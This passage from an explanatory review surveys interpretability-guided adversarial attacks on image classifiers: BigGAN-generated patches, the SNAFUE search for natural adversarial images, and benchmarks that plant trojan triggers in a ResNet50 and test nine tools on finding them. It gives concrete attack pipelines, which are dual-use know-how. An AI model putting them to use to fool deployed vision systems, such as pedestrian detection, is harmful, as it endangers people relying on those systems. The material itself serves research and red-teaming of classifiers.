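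They also tried their attacks on three other scene classifiers. The igloo did not work across the networks, so they judged it a quirk of the first one. But when they coloured the water in a swimming hole blue, many of the networks classified the image as a grotto, which they took as a sign of bias in the shared training data. Trying the baseball on other networks would be an easy extra check. It would not be decisive, because stitching and teeth look alike, and two networks could both confuse them for that reason alone.

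The formulas describe only the strongest 0.5% of a neuron's activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) argues that this leaves out most of what a neuron does. A neuron that fired strongly for baseballs and half as strongly for sharks' mouths might get a formula that mentions only baseballs.

Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, described neurons with phrases instead of formulas. They trained a captioning model on people's descriptions of about 20,000 neurons, then picked out neurons whose captions combined very different things, in one case animals and vehicles. Pasting a military vehicle into an unrelated picture made the classifier answer "amphibian". That answer was close to correct, because ImageNet's class "amphibian" is for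 amphibious vehicles, but they present it as a confusion between a vehicle and an animal.

Another of their experiments is more convincing. They trained a ResNet18 on ten classes and wrote the correct class name in the corner of half the training pictures. Its accuracy was 69.9% on ordinary pictures but 58.8% on pictures with a random class name in the corner. Deleting 13 neurons whose captions mentioned text raised accuracy on the pictures with random names by 4.9 percentage points. This resembles the suppression check proposed above for the baseball, but here the network had certainly learned the feature from context. The repair was only partial, perhaps because about 300 of the 1,024 neurons they examined responded to text.

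### Patches from an image generator

A search that starts from neurons is hard to aim at a chosen pair of classes, such as whale and shark, because the attacks it finds depend on which odd neurons turn up. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) started from the pair instead. They optimized a patch for it, looked for something recognizable in the patch, and tested their interpretation by pasting in a photograph of that thing.

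The optimization builds on the adversarial patch of Brown and colleagues, in which an optimizer changes the pixels directly. Here it instead changes the internal activations of BigGAN, a network that generates realistic pictures. If δ is the change to those activations, the best change is:

δ̂ = arg min_δ E[ −log Pr(ŷ | A(x, δ, t, l)) + R ]

The other symbols are the same as in Brown and colleagues' formula, and the first term is their objective with its sign reversed. R mainly penalizes fine, noisy patterns. Since BigGAN tends to produce coherent shapes, its patches contain things people can name.

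Patches that made a ResNet50 mistake bees for flies contained coloured circles, which suggested a traffic light. When the researchers pasted a traffic light into a photograph that the network had classified as a bee with 55% confidence, it classified the result as a fly with 97% confidence. This is only one picture, and for each attack the researchers show the six pictures out of 50 in which the pasted object most increased the target's probability. Their examples therefore show that the attacks can work, but not how often they do. However, the researchers limited themselves to ten natural patches for this attack, which made a lucky find unlikely.

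In another case, the generated patches suggested that adding something blue would make the classifier label an Indian elephant as an African one, and a blue object did. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues compared their method with a baseline inspired by the Atlas, in which they computed images that maximize the score of each class. The images for "African elephant" were no bluer than those for "Indian elephant", and the images for "fly" contained little that looked like a traffic light. The researchers argue that an image made for one class shows what is typical of that class, and that two similar classes share most of those features. A patch optimized on pictures of Indian elephants can instead exploit whatever changes the classifier's label for those pictures in particular.

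The baseline was much weaker than an atlas, though. A comparison map separates evidence shared by both classes from evidence that favours one of them, and the baseline did not. An atlas of the two elephants might have shown the blue.

The same researchers tested a defence on five pairs of classes, including all three pairs from the Atlas. They used the ResNet50 to choose between the two classes of a pair, and trained it further on 1,024 images, half of them with an attack. For generated patches, accuracy rose by 38 percentage points on whales and sharks, 68 on frying pans and woks, and 69 on snorkels and scuba divers. This is only weak evidence that such training would remove the original error, because a network trained to resist generated patches may still misclassify an image when a photograph of a baseball is added.

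### Searching natural images automatically

A person still had to see a traffic light in the coloured circles. The automated search of Casper and colleagues, which they named SNAFUE (Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings), replaces this step with a comparison of activations. Their target was a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet. For each pair of source and target classes, the program works as follows:

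1. It optimizes 30 patches with BigGAN and keeps the ten that work best.
2. It runs these ten patches through the ResNet18 and records the averaged activations just before the class scores, a list of 512 numbers for each patch. It also needs the same list for every image in a pool of 265,457 natural images, but it can compute these once and reuse them for every pair.
3. It measures the cosine similarity between each natural image's list and each patch's list, after reducing the weight of neurons whose activations vary a lot among the ten patches.
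4. It keeps the 300 natural images most similar to any of the patches, leaving out images for which the network's own ten best guesses include the target class.
5. It pastes each of the 300 at random positions into 50 validation pictures of the source class, and keeps the ten that raise the target's probability most.

The comparison in step 3 makes the search practical by narrowing the pool to 300 candidates. Testing these on 50 pictures takes 15,000 pasted images for each pair, while testing the whole pool would take more than 13 million. Each pasted image covers about 15% of the picture.

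The filter in step 4 is meant to remove patches that merely show the target class, but it let through pictures of African elephants when the target was "Indian elephant". It may also remove images that the search is meant to find. If the network ranked "great white shark" tenth among its guesses for a photograph of a baseball, the program would never try that photograph on a whale.

Casper and colleagues knew of nine successful copy/paste attacks on ImageNet classifiers, three each from the Atlas article, Hernandez and colleagues, and the work with BigGAN. SNAFUE found working patches for all nine pairs of classes. In most cases the patches showed features similar to those people had found, and some showed features nobody had reported.

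A network with a different design from InceptionV1 can also mistake a grey whale for a great white shark when a natural image covers part of the whale. This doesn't show that both networks make the mistake for the same reason, because different objects can push the classification towards shark in different ways.

People still have to say what the ten chosen images have in common. The researchers tried to automate this by having the captioning model BLIP describe each image and ChatGPT summarize the captions. This worked for sets of cats and of children. For a set of red and orange cars, the summary mentioned the cars but not their colour, and for objects with parallel stripes, ChatGPT found no common theme. These were early models, and newer ones would probably do better, but the failures still matter because a summary that names the object but not its colour or pattern leaves out what a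 multi-use feature responds to. For example, "various kinds of ball" would be a correct caption for a set of baseballs but would omit the stitching.

### Why similar classes are easier

Casper and colleagues then extended the search to every ImageNet class, pairing each source class with the five target classes that the network most often confused with it. Of the 50,000 natural patches tested across these 5,000 pairs, 3,451 (6.9%) succeeded on at least half of the source pictures. For 963 of the pairs (about 19%), at least one patch did so.

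The Atlas's average of two in five is higher, but it comes from three pairs and patches that Carter and colleagues chose by hand. The control is a better comparison. Patches cut from real pictures of the target class, and selected in the same proportion, reached the same level 10.4% of the time, so even a piece of the target class usually fails to change the answer when it covers 15% of the picture. The images found by the search reached that level about two thirds as often, although most of them presumably showed something other than the target class.

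Both figures are probably somewhat too high. The program chose the ten best patches by testing them on 50 source pictures, and the researchers apparently measured success on the same 50. This favours patches that happened to suit those pictures. The control is affected too, so the comparison between the two figures is more reliable than either figure alone.

They also report that in all but one of the 5,000 pairs, at least one natural patch fooled the network on at least one picture. This is a much weaker result, because each pair had 500 combinations of patch and picture and the network already tended to confuse the two classes. One picture close to the boundary between them would be enough for a pair to count.

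It was far harder to make the network confuse unrelated classes. The researchers took ten classes of clothing as sources and ten related to traffic as targets, because clothing usually appears with people and a vehicle's vision system must not overlook a pedestrian. Only one of the 1,000 natural patches for these 100 pairs succeeded on at least half of the source pictures, while the generated patches usually did.

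This fits the invented scores for the whale, where "baseball" becomes the top class before "great white shark" can if the shark's score starts too far behind. On a picture of a cardigan, adding a baseball would probably make the classifier answer "baseball" or leave its answer unchanged. Generated patches are less affected because the optimizer also keeps the scores of rival classes low.

Casper and colleagues leave open whether the limit comes from copy/paste attacks themselves or from SNAFUE. SNAFUE considers only natural images whose activations resemble those of a generated patch, so it may miss objects that fool the classifier in some other way.

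### Testing the tools on planted flaws

Nobody knows how many flaws an ordinary classifier has, so counting a tool's successful attacks gives little indication of how many flaws it misses. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) therefore planted flaws themselves, training a ResNet50 further so that each of 12 triggers produced a particular wrong answer. Four triggers were small pasted images, such as a smiley emoji that produced "bullfrog". Four were visual styles applied to the whole picture, and four were objects that occur naturally in photographs, such as a fork that produced "cicada".

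They then used nine tools to generate images that might reveal each trigger. For every trigger, people saw ten such images and picked the trigger from eight options. A thousand people took part, 100 for each tool and another 100 who saw the output of all nine together. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

No single tool brought people above 50%. The best were SNAFUE, two methods based on image generators, and one form of feature visualization applied to the score of the target class. None of the tools worked for the visual styles. Combining all nine gave the best results overall, but the margin was not statistically significant.

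Feature visualizations of single inner neurons did worse than visualizations of the class score. The tools did not include an atlas, so this result is not direct evidence against it. Casper, Li and colleagues suggest that networks recognize a trigger through several neurons at once, which is also why Carter and colleagues visualized whole activation vectors. The atlas's dependence on its sample of photographs is a bigger problem here. If the sample contains no smiley emojis, no cell will look like one. Baseballs could appear in the atlas because "baseball" is an ImageNet class. An object absent from the data could change a whale's classification in the same way without ever appearing in an atlas.

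SNAFUE also depends on its pool of images, and the pool described in 2022 included four of the planted triggers. If the comparison used the same pool, SNAFUE had an advantage it wouldn't have when searching for an unknown flaw. The planted flaws may also have been unusually easy to find. The pasted images worked at least 92% of the time, and Casper, Li and colleagues acknowledge that networks tend to learn planted associations more strongly than accidental ones. The natural objects, which worked 31% to 43% of the time, are a closer match to the patches from the Atlas.

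### Features from sparse autoencoders

More recent work on vision models often uses sparse autoencoders, which could help explain the baseball patch. An autoencoder feature that was active for both a baseball's seam and a shark's mouth would support a shared detector more directly than the icon does. But someone would first have to establish what makes the feature active.

That can be difficult, as Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) found in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*. They studied a vision transformer version of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. A vision transformer cuts the picture into small squares and lets information pass between all of them. Researchers usually name a feature after the squares where it is most active, but the cause may lie elsewhere in the picture. One feature, which Han and colleagues call "despair", was most active on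 a patch of background floor, but spilled pills elsewhere in the picture caused this activity. Another looked like a detector for open mouths, but it also needed eyes and a nose, so they call it "roaring face".

Their method uses attribution to trace a feature's activation back to squares of the original picture. To check this, they start with a blank image, put the squares back in order of attribution, and measure how quickly the feature reactivates. The feature recovered faster this way than when they put back the squares with the highest activation first. They also inspected 100 features in each layer by hand. In one late layer, about 14% of these features were most active somewhere other than the part of the picture that caused the activation.

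To test the baseball in a similar way, a researcher could find a feature that responds to sharks' open mouths, place only the seam of a ball on a blank image, and measure the feature's response. Han and colleagues put back pieces of the same picture and measured the feature, not a class, so they did not test whether a foreign object could change a label. Even if the feature responded strongly to the seam, the researcher would still need to paste the ball onto a whale and check the classifier's label. In the studies described here, the latest network tested with an attack from grey whale to great white shark is the ResNet18 that Casper and colleagues used, which is a convolutional classifier like InceptionV1.
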